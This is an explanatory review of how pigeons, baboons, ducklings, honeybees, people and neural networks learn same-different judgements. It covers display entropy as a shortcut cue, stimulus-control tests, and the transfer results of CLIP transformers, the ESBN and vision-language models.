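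But widening the patterns from three pixels to seven made no significant difference, even though this raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion. Memorising individual patterns could not have worked with that many. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. Each template works for any pattern but only for one relative position of the two patterns, and a wider picture allows many more relative positions. This explains the effect of picture width well, but it explains the effect of the number of patterns in the picture less well, because one template should still be enough to detect a matching pair when other patterns are present.

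On this account, the network memorised arrangements and compared pixels within each one, which resembles restricted-domain learning more than item memory. The pigeons did not have to deal with varied arrangements, because their two pictures always appeared in the same places. Not all networks have this limit, since later researchers tested pretrained networks that could judge pairs in random positions.

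### Which objects make good training examples?

Tartaglini and colleagues varied the kind of training object while keeping the number of objects constant. They fine-tuned each copy of the same CLIP-pretrained transformer on one of four kinds of object, then tested it on all four. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Outlines | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographs |
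|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

More varied training examples don't remove a shortcut if the shortcut's cue varies in step with the right answer. Photographs vary in more ways than outlines do, but they produced a narrower rule. Two different outlines differ only in shape, whereas a network could get every picture in the coloured set right by checking colour, texture or shape alone. After fine-tuning on the coloured shapes, the transformer called pairs with matching colour and texture but different shapes "same" 89% of the time. After fine-tuning on shapes covered in uniform grey, it did so only 2% of the time.

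Tartaglini and colleagues found that a badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different" accounts for only part of the drop to 50%. The advantage of outlines depends on the network. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 averaged 88.9% on unfamiliar kinds after training on handwritten characters and 83.9% after training on outlines. Both networks did better after training on colourless line drawings than on coloured shapes or photographs.

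Pretraining also provides variety. Tartaglini and colleagues compared CLIP pretraining with pretraining on two ImageNet collections of 1.2 million and 14 million images, both far smaller than CLIP's dataset. CLIP pretraining helped more, which they suggest might be due to the diversity of its images, their number, or captions with phrases such as "two of". Their experiments can't separate these possibilities.

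### Training on nine kinds of shape at once

Training on several kinds of shape might remove shortcuts that training on one kind leaves available. Puebla and Bowers trained ResNets this way in 2022, but same-different performance transferred poorly to the four sets left out of training. In 2024 they repeated the test with ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP-pretrained transformer, and added a match-to-sample task. This time they trained on nine sets and tested on the same four.

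All three models learned most of the nine training sets to high accuracy, but the varied training clearly improved performance on the four new sets only for match-to-sample, and mainly for GAMR and the transformer. On same-different, GAMR did best but was still markedly worse on the new sets than on the training sets. The transformer did poorly on the new sets, although after a single pass through the training data it had reached 99% accuracy on new pictures of the kinds it was trained on.

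The nine training sets may be less varied than they seem, because six of them contained polygons drawn with small changes to one procedure, such as thicker lines, a random line colour or a black filling. These changes alter how the shapes look but not how two "different" shapes differ. In the test sets of rectangles and straight lines, however, two "different" shapes differed only in size. A network could learn all six polygon sets while ignoring small differences in size.

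This would also explain the better results at match-to-sample, where an exact copy is a better match than a near copy even if the difference is slight. In the same-different task, the network has to classify a slight difference as "same" or "different". Adding a few sets whose "different" pairs vary slightly in size would test this explanation.

### Many small problems for networks

In their meta-learning experiment, Gupta and colleagues changed the structure of training but kept the pictures the same. They took their network designs from Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) and generated 1,000 episodes for each of the ten kinds of shape. For ordinary training, they pooled the pictures from all the episodes.

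On new pictures of the ten training kinds, the six-layer network was almost perfect after meta-learning, while the two-layer network was at chance on most kinds. Ordinary training mostly left the networks at chance, but a two-layer network scored 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because these are the only two sets made entirely of straight lines that meet at right angles. In the scrambled set, the "different" pictures pair an intact polygon with a scrambled one, so if the "same" pictures contain only intact polygons, a network could also succeed by detecting scrambling, without comparing the shapes.

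An episode resembles one of Harlow's problems in that what the network learns from the practice pictures counts only if it helps with other pictures. But Harlow's monkeys had to discover which object was correct in each problem, whereas the labels "same" and "different" meant the same thing in every episode. Gupta and colleagues point out that meta-learning normally prepares a network for many tasks, but they used it to change how a network learns a single task.

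Gupta and colleagues' results are good evidence that the structure of training matters for small networks, but weaker evidence that it makes a rule more abstract, because the networks with ordinary training had mostly failed to learn any rule whose transfer could be tested. A fairer comparison would use an ordinarily trained network that had mastered the same kinds of training shape. Gupta and colleagues also report that their six-layer meta-trained network outperformed Puebla and Bowers's pretrained ResNets on lines, arrows and scrambled shapes. But those ResNets had learned same-different from one kind of outline, while the meta-trained network had learned it from nine kinds of shape, so both the method and the variety of the training differed.

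### Is there a similar curve for networks?

The pigeons were trained on colour travel slides and tested on new ones from the same broad category, so their curve measures what would be called in-distribution transfer in networks. Tartaglini and colleagues' CLIP-pretrained transformers scored nearly 100% on in-distribution tests after training with 1,200 objects. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 1,200 outlines stayed at chance. Both results are for a single number of training objects, so they don't show how transfer changes as that number grows.

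An experimenter could measure such a curve by fine-tuning separate copies of one network on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 objects, keeping the total number of training pictures constant, and testing every copy on the same new objects. Training the copies separately would avoid the carryover that complicated the pigeon results. The experimenter could then retrain the best copy on eight objects to see whether its domain shrinks as the pigeons' did.

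The number of training items probably doesn't explain why networks fail on unfamiliar kinds of shape. Puebla and Bowers trained networks on tens of thousands of random outlines, far more than the 256 pictures that were enough for pigeons, and the networks still did badly on rectangles and arrows. For pretrained networks, the kind of variety matters more than the number of items, especially whether the training pairs differ in the same ways as the test pairs and whether the network can get the answer from colour or texture.

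## Can the variability of a display pass for a judgement of sameness?

In the set-size experiments, pigeons saw two pictures at a time and needed 256 training pictures to transfer fully. They need far fewer when each display contains more items. Young and Wasserman (1997), in *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, trained birds on displays of 16 small computer icons, either all identical or all different, placed at random in a five-by-five grid. Each bird learned with a set of only 16 icons, pecking a green button for one kind of display and a red button for the other.

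Young and Wasserman report in *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* that the four birds' scores averaged 93% on the training displays after 4,800 trials and 79% on displays made from 16 new icons. The pigeons in the 1983 experiment did much worse on new pictures, despite far more practice.

This is a good transfer result, but the two kinds of display also differ in variety, a cue the birds could use with any icons. To find out what the birds were using, Young and Wasserman showed them displays with intermediate levels of variety.

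### Mixed displays

A mixed display contains some identical icons and some different ones. A bird that had learned the rule "all the same" should call every mixed display "different", while a bird that had learned "all different" should call them all "same".

The birds' answers shifted gradually with the variety in the display. In one experiment, the displays contained two, four or eight kinds of icon in equal numbers, and the birds chose "different" more often as the number of kinds rose. Their answers also shifted gradually in another experiment, which combined copies of one icon with 2, 4, 8, 12 or 14 icons that each appeared once. In a third, every display had four kinds of icon, in proportions that ranged from 13 copies of one kind and one of each other kind to four copies of each. The birds still answered "different" more often as the proportions evened out, so they were not simply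 responding to the number of kinds.

Young and Wasserman measured this variety as entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the icons in the display that belong to one kind, and the sum runs over all the kinds present. The result is in bits. Four displays show how it works:

- Sixteen identical icons are one kind, with p = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits.
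- Sixteen different icons are 16 kinds, each with p = 1/16. Since log₂ (1/16) = −4, the entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits.
- Two different icons are two kinds, each with p = 1/2, so the entropy is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit.
- Eight copies of one icon and eight single icons give 1/2 × 1 for the copies and 8 × 1/16 × 4 for the single icons, which makes 2.5 bits.

According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, entropy accounted for 85% of the variance in the birds' answers that was due to display type. The number of kinds of icon accounted for 70%, and the frequency of the most common icon for 60%. These figures exclude the training displays, so they are not inflated by the two extremes the birds already knew.

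A more specific prediction is that displays with equal entropy get the same answers even if their make-up differs. For example, a display of eight pairs of icons has 3 bits of entropy, and a display with six copies of one icon and ten others that appear once each has almost the same amount. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, report that animals treat such displays alike.

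### Displays with fewer icons

The relations "all the same" and "all different" apply to displays of any size, but the entropy of an all-different display depends on the number of icons. It falls from 4 bits for 16 icons to 3 bits for eight, 2 for four and 1 for two. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, however many icons there are.

A bird that has learned one response to 0 bits and another to 4 bits might give a new display the response for the nearer value. It would then call two different icons "same", because they have 1 bit, which is nearer to 0 than to 4. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* describes an experiment by Young, Wasserman and Garner that confirmed this prediction. As the experimenters removed icons, the birds' answers to identical icons didn't change, but they called different icons "same" more and more often, and did so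 consistently when there were only two.

A bird with a habit of pecking "same" at sparse displays would also produce this result. But that habit cannot explain the results with the mixed displays, which always contained 16 icons. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that these birds were judging variability.

Blaisdell and Cook, in *Two-item same–different concept learning in pigeons*, taught six birds a same-different task with two coloured or shaped items, so the error does not mean that pigeons can't tell two icons apart. The birds trained on 16 icons had never had to respond to a difference as small as 1 bit. Two-item tasks can't settle which cue a bird uses, though, because two items have either 0 bits or 1 bit of entropy. A bird that has learned to separate those values will give the same answers as one that judges the relation.

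### Orderly textures

Sixteen identical icons also form a more regular texture than 16 different ones. This is close to Bennett's suggestion that an animal might see a display of matching parts as having one simple feature. Young and Wasserman, in *Conclusions*, describe testing this possibility with pigeons by shifting each icon a few random pixels vertically and horizontally until the two kinds of display had nearly identical spatial frequency spectra, a measure of how regular a pattern is at fine and coarse scales. The shifts did not affect the birds' accuracy.

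Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)*, repeated much of the programme with six baboons. The animals transferred to new icons, and their answers to mixed displays followed entropy more closely than several rival measures. Displays of jittered and blurred icons again suggested that the baboons did not rely on spatial orderliness. Hochmann and colleagues note that the baboons' training carried over from 16 icons to 8 but not to 2. The baboons also had difficulty telling 16 identical icons from 13 identical ones with three odd ones, a display with about 1 bit of entropy.

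These controls rule out one alternative explanation to entropy, but they don't show that the animals compared the icons. A variable display could differ from a uniform one in other ways that jitter and blur don't remove.

### How people respond

Most people sort these displays into two categories. Young and Wasserman trained people the way they had trained pigeons, then showed them mixed displays. About 80% of the people answered "different" to nearly all the mixed displays, however little they varied, and answered "same" only when every icon matched. The other 20% gave graded answers.

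People can also use entropy to classify displays by how variable they are when categories don't help, as Young and Wasserman (2001) found in *Entropy and Variability Discrimination*. In one experiment, every training display contained a mix of items and had an entropy of either 1 bit or 3 bits, so people could not separate the two kinds by checking whether all the items were the same. Their answers to other displays followed entropy closely.

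About half of the people were like the pigeons and called displays of different icons "same" more often as the number of icons fell. The rest seemed to use relative entropy, which is a display's entropy divided by the highest possible for its number of items. Relative entropy is 1 for any display in which all the icons differ, whether there are two or 16. Removing icons therefore can't show that a subject relies on it, but a mixed display can, because relative entropy, like entropy, takes intermediate values when only some of the icons match.

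Even graded answers may come from a categorical rule. Hochmann and colleagues asked 98 adults to match 16-icon displays, and 71% of them gave graded answers to the mixed displays. Their answers changed much more between displays with four and eight odd icons than between displays with none and four, although entropy rises by a similar amount in each case. Someone using entropy should be more sensitive at the low end of the scale. For example, Young and Wasserman's *The pigeon's discrimination of visual entropy* reports a logarithmic relation between entropy and pigeons' responses. Hochmann and colleagues think the adults had learned the categories "all the same" and "all different" and sorted each mixed display into the category it resembled more.

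Special treatment of uniform displays can mislead in the opposite direction. *Detecting variety* (2002) reports that both people and pigeons find it easier to separate uniform displays from all others than to do the same for all-different displays. Entropy also predicts this result, so it does not by itself show that the pigeons have a category of sameness. One odd icon raises the entropy of a uniform display from 0 to 0.34 bits, whereas one repeated icon lowers that of an all-different display only from 4 to 3.875 bits.

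### What entropy leaves out

Variability explained pigeons' choices less completely when the birds saw the icons one at a time. In *Successive Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe four birds that pecked through lists of 16 icons, either all identical or all different, before choosing a button. After training with one set of icons, the birds scored 92% on familiar lists but only 57% on new ones. Training with a second set raised their score on new lists to 73%.

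The experimenters then changed the order of the icons while keeping the entropy constant. For example, two lists might each contain four copies of four icons, and so have an entropy of 2 bits, but one could show them in blocks (aaaabbbbccccdddd) and the other could alternate them (abcdabcdabcdabcd). The birds were more likely to call a list "different" when it switched more often between icons. Icons near the end of the list also influenced their answers more than icons near the start.

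The birds' memory could explain these effects if they computed entropy only over the icons they remembered, but it can't explain the effect of shortening the lists. Any remembered part of a uniform list has an entropy of 0 bits, so the birds should have kept answering "same" to short uniform lists. Instead, their accuracy fell towards chance on both kinds of list. Young and Wasserman concluded that the birds also accumulate evidence, becoming more decided with each icon. Their model with entropy, memory and accumulation explained 89% of the variance, compared with 68% for entropy alone.

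Displays with a single odd icon raise a more basic problem. In *Not all same-different discriminations are created equal*, Gibson, Wasserman and Cook (2006) trained four pigeons to tell 16 identical icons from 16 different ones, and also from 15 identical icons with one odd one. The birds quickly learned the first distinction but failed to learn the second until they had to find the odd icon and peck it. If they had then learned by changing how much entropy they counted as "different", their answers in the 16-different task should also have changed, but they changed little. The birds seem to have learned to look for an odd item while still judging the other displays by overall variety.

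Robert Cook's earlier experiments support the same conclusion. His pigeons easily learned to detect a patch of different elements in a large, otherwise uniform array, although such arrays have slightly less than 1 bit of entropy. This is a smaller entropy contrast than in the two-icon displays that Young and Wasserman's birds found so hard.

### Variability within displays and sameness between them

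In the experiments so far, the variability of the display helped the bird get the right answer. In *Difficulties in the Learning of Same-Different Discrimination Using Multiple-Item Displays in Pigeons*, Shimada, Ohkita and colleagues (2026) showed pigeons two displays, one after the other, each with several items. The birds had to judge whether the displays were the same. Variability did not define the answer in this task, because two varied displays can be the same and two uniform ones can be different.

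The pigeons had great difficulty learning this. Their errors suggested that the entropy of each display may have been more salient to them than the relation between the displays. In a second experiment, Shimada and colleagues showed one display above the other so that the birds could compare them directly. Accuracy improved slightly when each display contained a single item, but the researchers thought the birds were very unlikely to succeed with several items using this method.

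This is weaker evidence for entropy than the mixed-display tests, because poor learning has many possible causes, including the memory load in the first experiment. It does suggest that variability could be a distraction as well as a shortcut. A subject that can compare two displays may still respond to something more noticeable in each one.

### Is entropy a shortcut or the root of the concept?

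Researchers largely agree about how pigeons treat these displays but disagree about what this implies about their concept of sameness. Hochmann and colleagues argue that entropy is a property of the whole array, whereas "same" and "different" are relations between the items in it. They accept that computing entropy involves detecting matches and mismatches, but regard this as low-level perception that doesn't give the animal a representation of either relation. On this view, the birds score high with 16 icons by using a shortcut, as their responses to two different icons show.

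Wasserman, Young and Castro (2021), in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, take the opposite view, concluding that entropy seems to "lie at the root of this basic abstract concept". Pigeons use entropy even with icons they have never seen, and baboons and adult humans can use it too. If entropy is the root of the concept, the animals' graded judgements and people's categorical ones have a common basis, and the species may differ mainly in degree.

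Entropy depends on several items taken together and not on what any of them looks like, so it is abstract in an important sense. It could also be the basis for a category. A subject that answered "same" at exactly 0 bits and "different" at anything higher would correctly judge whether all the items in any display matched. But the pigeons' training gave them no reason to put the cutoff there, since they had seen nothing between 0 and 4 bits.

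The experiment with one odd icon makes it less plausible that the birds simply shifted their cutoff. They could not learn to treat a display with 0.34 bits of entropy as "different" until they practised finding the odd icon, and that practice left their other judgements almost unchanged. Hochmann and colleagues also found that three-year-olds relied on entropy in matching tasks, while some four-year-olds separated displays that were "all the same" from all others and tended to explain their choices with words such as "same". This order of development is compatible with entropy being a starting point, but suggests that something else must be added.

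The evidence therefore supports entropy as an explanation of how pigeons and baboons judge large displays, but not as a complete account of the concept of sameness. If an experimenter defines "same" as a match between items, judging by entropy with a cutoff halfway up the scale is a shortcut. It classifies every training display correctly but labels two different icons "same".

### Could a network use the same cue?

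No published experiment seems to directly test whether a neural network relies on display entropy to judge sameness. The closest evidence comes from a study of human vision, which shows that a similar cue is easy to extract from a network's internal activity.

*Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* (Jacob, Pramod and Arun, 2025) starts from the finding that neurons in higher visual areas respond to several objects shown together with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. For identical objects, this average equals the response to one of them, while for different objects it lies between the individual responses and therefore nearer the centre of the space of possible responses. Jacob and colleagues call the distance from this centre visual homogeneity.

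Jacob and colleagues estimated the positions of 32 objects in this space from how quickly people could find one object among copies of another. Sixteen people then judged whether arrays contained an odd object. They were slowest when an array's homogeneity was close to the value separating the two answers. Response time correlated with homogeneity at 0.68 for arrays with an odd object and −0.71 for arrays without one. When Jacob and colleagues replaced the estimated positions with representations from pretrained neural networks, the same distance calculation predicted people's answers.

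A network that averages its representations of icons can imitate a judgement of sameness without comparing one icon with another. As a simplified case, suppose each icon is represented by a vector of length 1, and the vectors for different icons are at right angles. The average for a display then has length √(Σp²), where p is again the share of each kind of icon. This length is 1 for 16 identical icons and 0.25 for 16 different ones, so a cutoff halfway between these training displays would be 0.625. Two different icons give 0.71, so a network with that cutoff would make the pigeons' mistake of calling them "same".

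Real representations of different icons are not at right angles, and Jacob and colleagues' network result concerns human response times, not how networks solve the task. Still, many image networks average their features across the picture before answering, so the average's distance from the centre could be available to them as a cue without special training. This cue would also depend on how similar the icons are, because the average of two similar icons lies almost as far from the centre as either one alone. Entropy, by contrast, treats two icons as either the same kind or different kinds.

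### From 2 to 20 objects

Like pigeons, vision-language models can do better when there are more objects. Minegishi and colleagues varied the number of objects in each picture of their relational matching task from 2 to 20. They used 50 trials at each of ten object counts, two for each of their 25 combinations of a colour pattern and a size pattern. The table gives the share of trials on which each of four models chose the relational match over the object match when answering without written reasoning.

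| Model | 2 objects | 20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 10% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 53% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 67% |

The first three are mid-sized models with public weights, and GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller commercial model from OpenAI. Stronger models had little or no room to improve. Qwen3.5-4B's gain is small for sets of 50 trials, but its rate tended to rise across the ten sizes, with a correlation of 0.72. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that adding objects makes the relation more visually salient.

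A greater range of entropy can't be the whole explanation. The pigeons' all-different displays gained entropy with every added icon, but Minegishi and colleagues used only three colours and three sizes, so the entropy of either attribute can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, however many objects there are. Entropy can rise between two and three objects, where GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from about 48% to 23%, but adding more objects can't raise it past that limit, and the model's rate recovered as they were added.

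### Which trials can entropy solve?

Minegishi and colleagues did not calculate the entropy of their patterns, but it is easy to work out for three objects. The letters show which positions share a colour or a size.

| Pattern | Entropy |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0 bits |
| AAB, ABA or ABB | 0.918 bits |
| ABC | 1.585 bits |

A model could compare the entropy of the samples with the entropy of each option, for colour and size separately, and pick the closer option. This works if the samples have the size pattern ABA and the object match has AAA. It fails if the object match has AAB and the same colour pattern as the samples, because both options then have equal entropy. Only a model that represents the order of the objects can tell the two options apart.

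A correct combination of patterns can be paired with a wrong one in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, and in 96 of these the two have equal entropy on both attributes. If all 600 were equally common, a model that matched entropy perfectly and guessed on the ties would choose the relational match 92% of the time. The actual figure depends on how often each wrong pattern appears in the test. Colour and size entropy alone could not easily explain GPT-5.4's perfect score on the standard three-object trials if even a modest number of those trials were ties.

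Shape provides another variability cue. Within the sample and within the relational match, all objects have the same shape, but the object match mixes shapes. A model could solve every standard trial by choosing the option with uniform shape. Minegishi and colleagues removed this cue by giving the object match a single shape too, and the rates of six models changed by at most two percentage points. The six did not include any of the four models in the table above, whose gains might partly reflect mixed shapes becoming easier to notice as the number of objects grows.

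### A test for networks

For a direct test, an experimenter could start with this matching task, give every object match a single shape, and compare trials in which the options differ in entropy with trials in which they have equal entropy. A model that relies on entropy should do well when the options differ and have no basis for choosing the relational match when they are equal. Repeating the comparison at each number of objects, with enough colours for the entropy to keep rising, would show whether entropy causes the improvement with larger displays. All four pictures in a trial would need to have the same number of objects.

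The pigeon experiment would also be easy to run on a network. The experimenter would fine-tune the network on displays of 16 identical objects and displays of 16 different objects, freeze its weights, and test it on new objects in mixed and smaller displays. The table shows what four rules predict. The cutoff for each kind of entropy is halfway between its values for the two kinds of training display.

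| Test display | Entropy | Relative entropy | "Same" if all match | "Different" if all differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 identical objects | same | same | same | same |
| 2 different objects | same | different | different | different |
| 15 identical, 1 odd | same | same | different | same |
| 8 pairs | different | different | different | same |

Each column has a different set of answers, so the four displays can distinguish the rules. The experimenter should also measure how strongly the network favours each answer over the full range of mixed displays, since a cutoff could be in a different place. Displays with equal entropy but different make-up would help separate entropy from the averaging cue. For example, a display with eight copies each of two icons and a display with 13 copies of one icon and three others that each appear once both have about 1 bit of entropy, but under the simplified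 averaging model they lie at distances of 0.71 and 0.82 from the centre.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The network should also be tested on another task with the two-object displays, such as reporting which object is further left, to show that it can process such sparse pictures. Any two different objects should be about equally dissimilar, because a network with a fuzzy measure of sameness may classify similar objects as "same" however many there are. If the network could do the other task and still classified two clearly different objects as "same", as the pigeons did, variability would explain its success on the training displays better than the relation would.

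## Which surface cues do controlled stimuli uncover?

Researchers discovered the role of display entropy by building displays in which entropy no longer corresponded to the relation. Stimulus control applies this approach to any surface cue, either by removing the cue or by making it conflict with the relation.

In the earlier example, colour always gave the right answer in training. Painting every shape grey would remove this cue. With the red triangle beside the red square, colour and the relation lead to different answers. The table gives the ideal scores of three subjects, assuming that half of the grey pairs are the same.

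| What the subject uses | Colour as in training | Colour removed | Colour against the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape and colour, as the experimenter defined "same" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour if available, otherwise shape | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A subject who uses only colour calls every grey pair "same" and is right half the time. Removing colour doesn't expose the subject in the last row, who can use shape instead. A conflict test alone can't distinguish this subject from one who uses only colour, so an experimenter needs both tests.

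### Ducklings and pairs of objects

Imprinting is learning to follow a moving object seen soon after hatching. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) imprinted the ducklings described earlier on pairs of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. Wright and Kelly report that the ducklings then spent 30 minutes in darkness before a ten-minute test with two new pairs. According to Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different*, 32 of 47 ducklings in the shape experiment and 45 of 66 in the colour experiment (68% in each) followed the pair with the relation they had imprinted on.

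Because the objects were new, memory for particular objects can't explain the ducklings' preference. But a more robust statistical analysis in Hupé (2017), *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, called the conclusion into question. The stimuli are also a problem, because "same" and "different" pairs also differ in symmetry and overall variety, as Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019) acknowledge in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*.

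One experiment tested whether ducklings can imprint on variety alone. Twelve ducklings saw three cubes whose faces were grids of nine squares in mixed colours, 12 saw three cubes that were each a single colour, and 12 saw no cubes. All the ducklings then chose between a new mixed cube and a new plain one. In the first test, 10 of the 12 ducklings that had seen mixed cubes approached the mixed cube more often. Neither the ducklings that had seen plain cubes nor those that had seen none showed a significant preference.

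A duckling can prefer a mixed cube without comparing two objects, so variety is a plausible explanation for why ducklings that imprinted on "different" pairs followed new "different" pairs. It is a weaker explanation for ducklings that imprinted on "same" pairs, since exposure to plain cubes had no detectable effect, although the groups were small. The counts in Life Lines combine the two kinds of duckling, so they don't show whether one kind produced most of the effect.

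Rotating one object in each pair could remove symmetry as a cue. Variety is harder to remove because two different objects are always more varied than two identical ones. A later attempt with sounds was inconclusive. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, the birds had only a weak bias towards the length of the silent gap they had imprinted on.

### Honeybees and repeated stimuli

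The honeybees that matched gratings after training with colours also passed a harder transfer test, matching visual stimuli after learning to match odours. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure, in which a bee flew past a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then chose between two arms, one of which had the same stimulus. Bees took about 60 trials to learn this and then chose correctly about 75% of the time, even with new stimuli that earned no reward. They could also learn to choose the stimulus that did not match.

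An odour doesn't resemble a colour, so stimulus generalisation can't explain this transfer. But the matching option also differs from the other one in that the bee has just encountered it. Cope and colleagues built a network, based on the known wiring of the bee brain, that uses only this cue. It works in three steps:

1. Cells in a region called the mushroom body respond to each stimulus. In real bees, their response can be up to 50% weaker when a stimulus is repeated, and the effect lasts several minutes.
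2. A second group of cells has a high threshold. These cells fire only when the first response is at full strength, which means that the stimulus is not a repeat.
3. The second group inhibits the neurons that make the bee approach, and learning changes the strength of this inhibition. If approaching the non-repeated stimulus earns nothing, inhibition grows and the bee comes to choose the match. If it earns a reward, inhibition weakens and the bee comes to choose the other option.

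The third step works the same way for every stimulus, so what the network learns applies to new ones. Cope and colleagues report that the network learned both tasks at about the same rate as real bees and transferred them to new stimuli. It needed learning in the inhibitory pathway but not in the pathway that links particular stimuli to responses.

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, a review that discusses this model, concludes that very small nervous systems can extract the regularities behind a concept. The model supports this conclusion if the concept is "what I have just encountered". It responds differently to repeated and novel stimuli, which is enough for match-to-sample, but it does not obviously explain how a bee would compare two stimuli seen at the same time.

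It also doesn't show that bees solve the task this way. Cope and colleagues set the size of the response drop to fit recordings from bees, so the drop is not a prediction. The model also starts with a preference for non-repeated stimuli, which the bees' early choices hint at, and this is somewhat better evidence. A conflict test would be more decisive. If the experimenter showed the bee the non-matching stimulus shortly before it reached the sample at the entrance, both options would be repeats. A bee that relied on repetition should then do much worse than one that remembered which stimulus was the sample.

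### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) also combines a built-in measure of repetition with a learned response to it. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) tested it on 100 written characters, each in its own small image. After learning same-different with only two characters, the network scored at least 95% on the other 98.

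An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, z. A separate controller gives the answer but never receives z. It receives only a score for how similar the current image is to each stored one. When there are two images, this score is

c = σ(γ(z₁·z₂) + β)

The dot product z₁·z₂ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The network learns γ and β, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Since only one image is in memory when the second arrives, c is the only information the controller receives about the pair.

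In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call this kind of restriction a relational bottleneck and argue that it guarantees abstract representations in the controller. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) takes the idea further with CoRelNet, a network that bases its answer entirely on a table of similarity scores.

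Puebla and Bowers found that the ESBN transferred perfectly when the objects were centred, could not learn the task when they were in random positions, and switched its answer from "same" to "different" when a single pixel changed. When they compared the network's weights before and after training with centred objects, the encoder's had not changed, so all the learning had taken place in the controller. They concluded that the network was exploiting the strong signal from the dot product.

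One pixel should change z only slightly, so the dot product alone doesn't easily explain its effect. A more likely cause is temporal context normalisation, an earlier step in the original network. For each number in z, this step subtracts the average over the images in the trial and divides by the standard deviation. If the number is a for the first image and b for the second, the average is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. The two values therefore become +1 and −1 however small the difference between a and b, unless a and b are equal, in which case both become 0.

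Identical images therefore have a dot product of 0, while images that differ even slightly have one of about −D, where D is the length of the list. The network then rescales these two values, but they remain different. If Puebla and Bowers's version of the ESBN included this step, it would explain all their results. Any new pair of identical images gives 0, so transfer is perfect, and changing one pixel gives about −D. When the objects are in random positions, "same" and "different" pairs both give about −D, so the controller has no difference to learn from.

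Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, accept that the ESBN can be brittle when objects shift or images contain noise. They argue that such networks rely on input already divided into objects, and they built a successor, listed earlier as OCRAbs, that makes this division itself. Its "slots" compete to account for the pixels in a picture, and each slot yields one list for the object's features and another for its position. Only the features enter the dot product, so moving an object should matter much less. They report that the network generalised well from as few as five training objects to 95 new ones, even when each object was shifted at random by up to five pixels.

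Puebla and Bowers reject this defence of the ESBN. They had already given the network each object in a separate image, and it still failed when the objects moved within those images. It also reacted to one changed pixel in images of pure noise, which contain no object. They concluded that the ESBN compares entire images. They also regard OCRAbs's limited transfer to unfamiliar shapes as evidence against the claims made for the successor.

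The two sides seem to mean different things by a separated object. Puebla and Bowers supplied images that each contained one object, while OCRAbs is meant to compare descriptions with position removed. If those descriptions were perfect, even an exact matcher could judge whether two shapes were the same, but producing them would be most of the work. The bottleneck prevents the controller from using the features of individual objects, but it can't ensure that the similarity score measures what the experimenter means by "same", and in the ESBN the score did not. Researchers still combine object separation with a relational bottleneck. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes separating objects and then restricting the network to relations as the two stages of recent work.

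### Colour, texture and shape

Tartaglini and colleagues used both forms of control on vision transformers. They removed the colour from their coloured, textured shapes to make a grey version, and removed both colour and texture to make a masked version in uniform grey. A transformer trained from scratch on the coloured shapes scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes, 66.2% on the grey version and 62.6% on the masked version. A CLIP-pretrained transformer then trained on the same coloured shapes was nearly perfect on all three, which suggested that it had no strong preference for colour or texture.

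The conflict test used eight sets of pairs, covering every combination of matching and non-matching colour, texture and shape. Only pairs that matched in all three respects counted as "same". The table shows how often each network classified pairs as "same", and the column headings give the kind of shape used in training.

| What matches | From scratch, coloured | CLIP, coloured | CLIP, grey | CLIP, masked |
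|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape | 15% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Texture | 17% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 6% | 24% |
| Colour | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Colour and shape | 87% | 41% | 26% | 47% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% | 59% | 2% |
| Everything | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the transformer trained from scratch, adding a matching shape to a matching colour raised the rate of "same" answers by only one percentage point.

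The CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes had passed the removal test, but it still called most pairs "same" when only their shapes differed. It could judge shape when nothing else was available, but mostly ignored it when colour and texture matched, much like the third subject in the table at the start of the section. It seems to have combined the three kinds of match, giving shape the least weight. It wasn't relying on colour alone, since it called pairs that matched only in colour "same" just 12% of the time.

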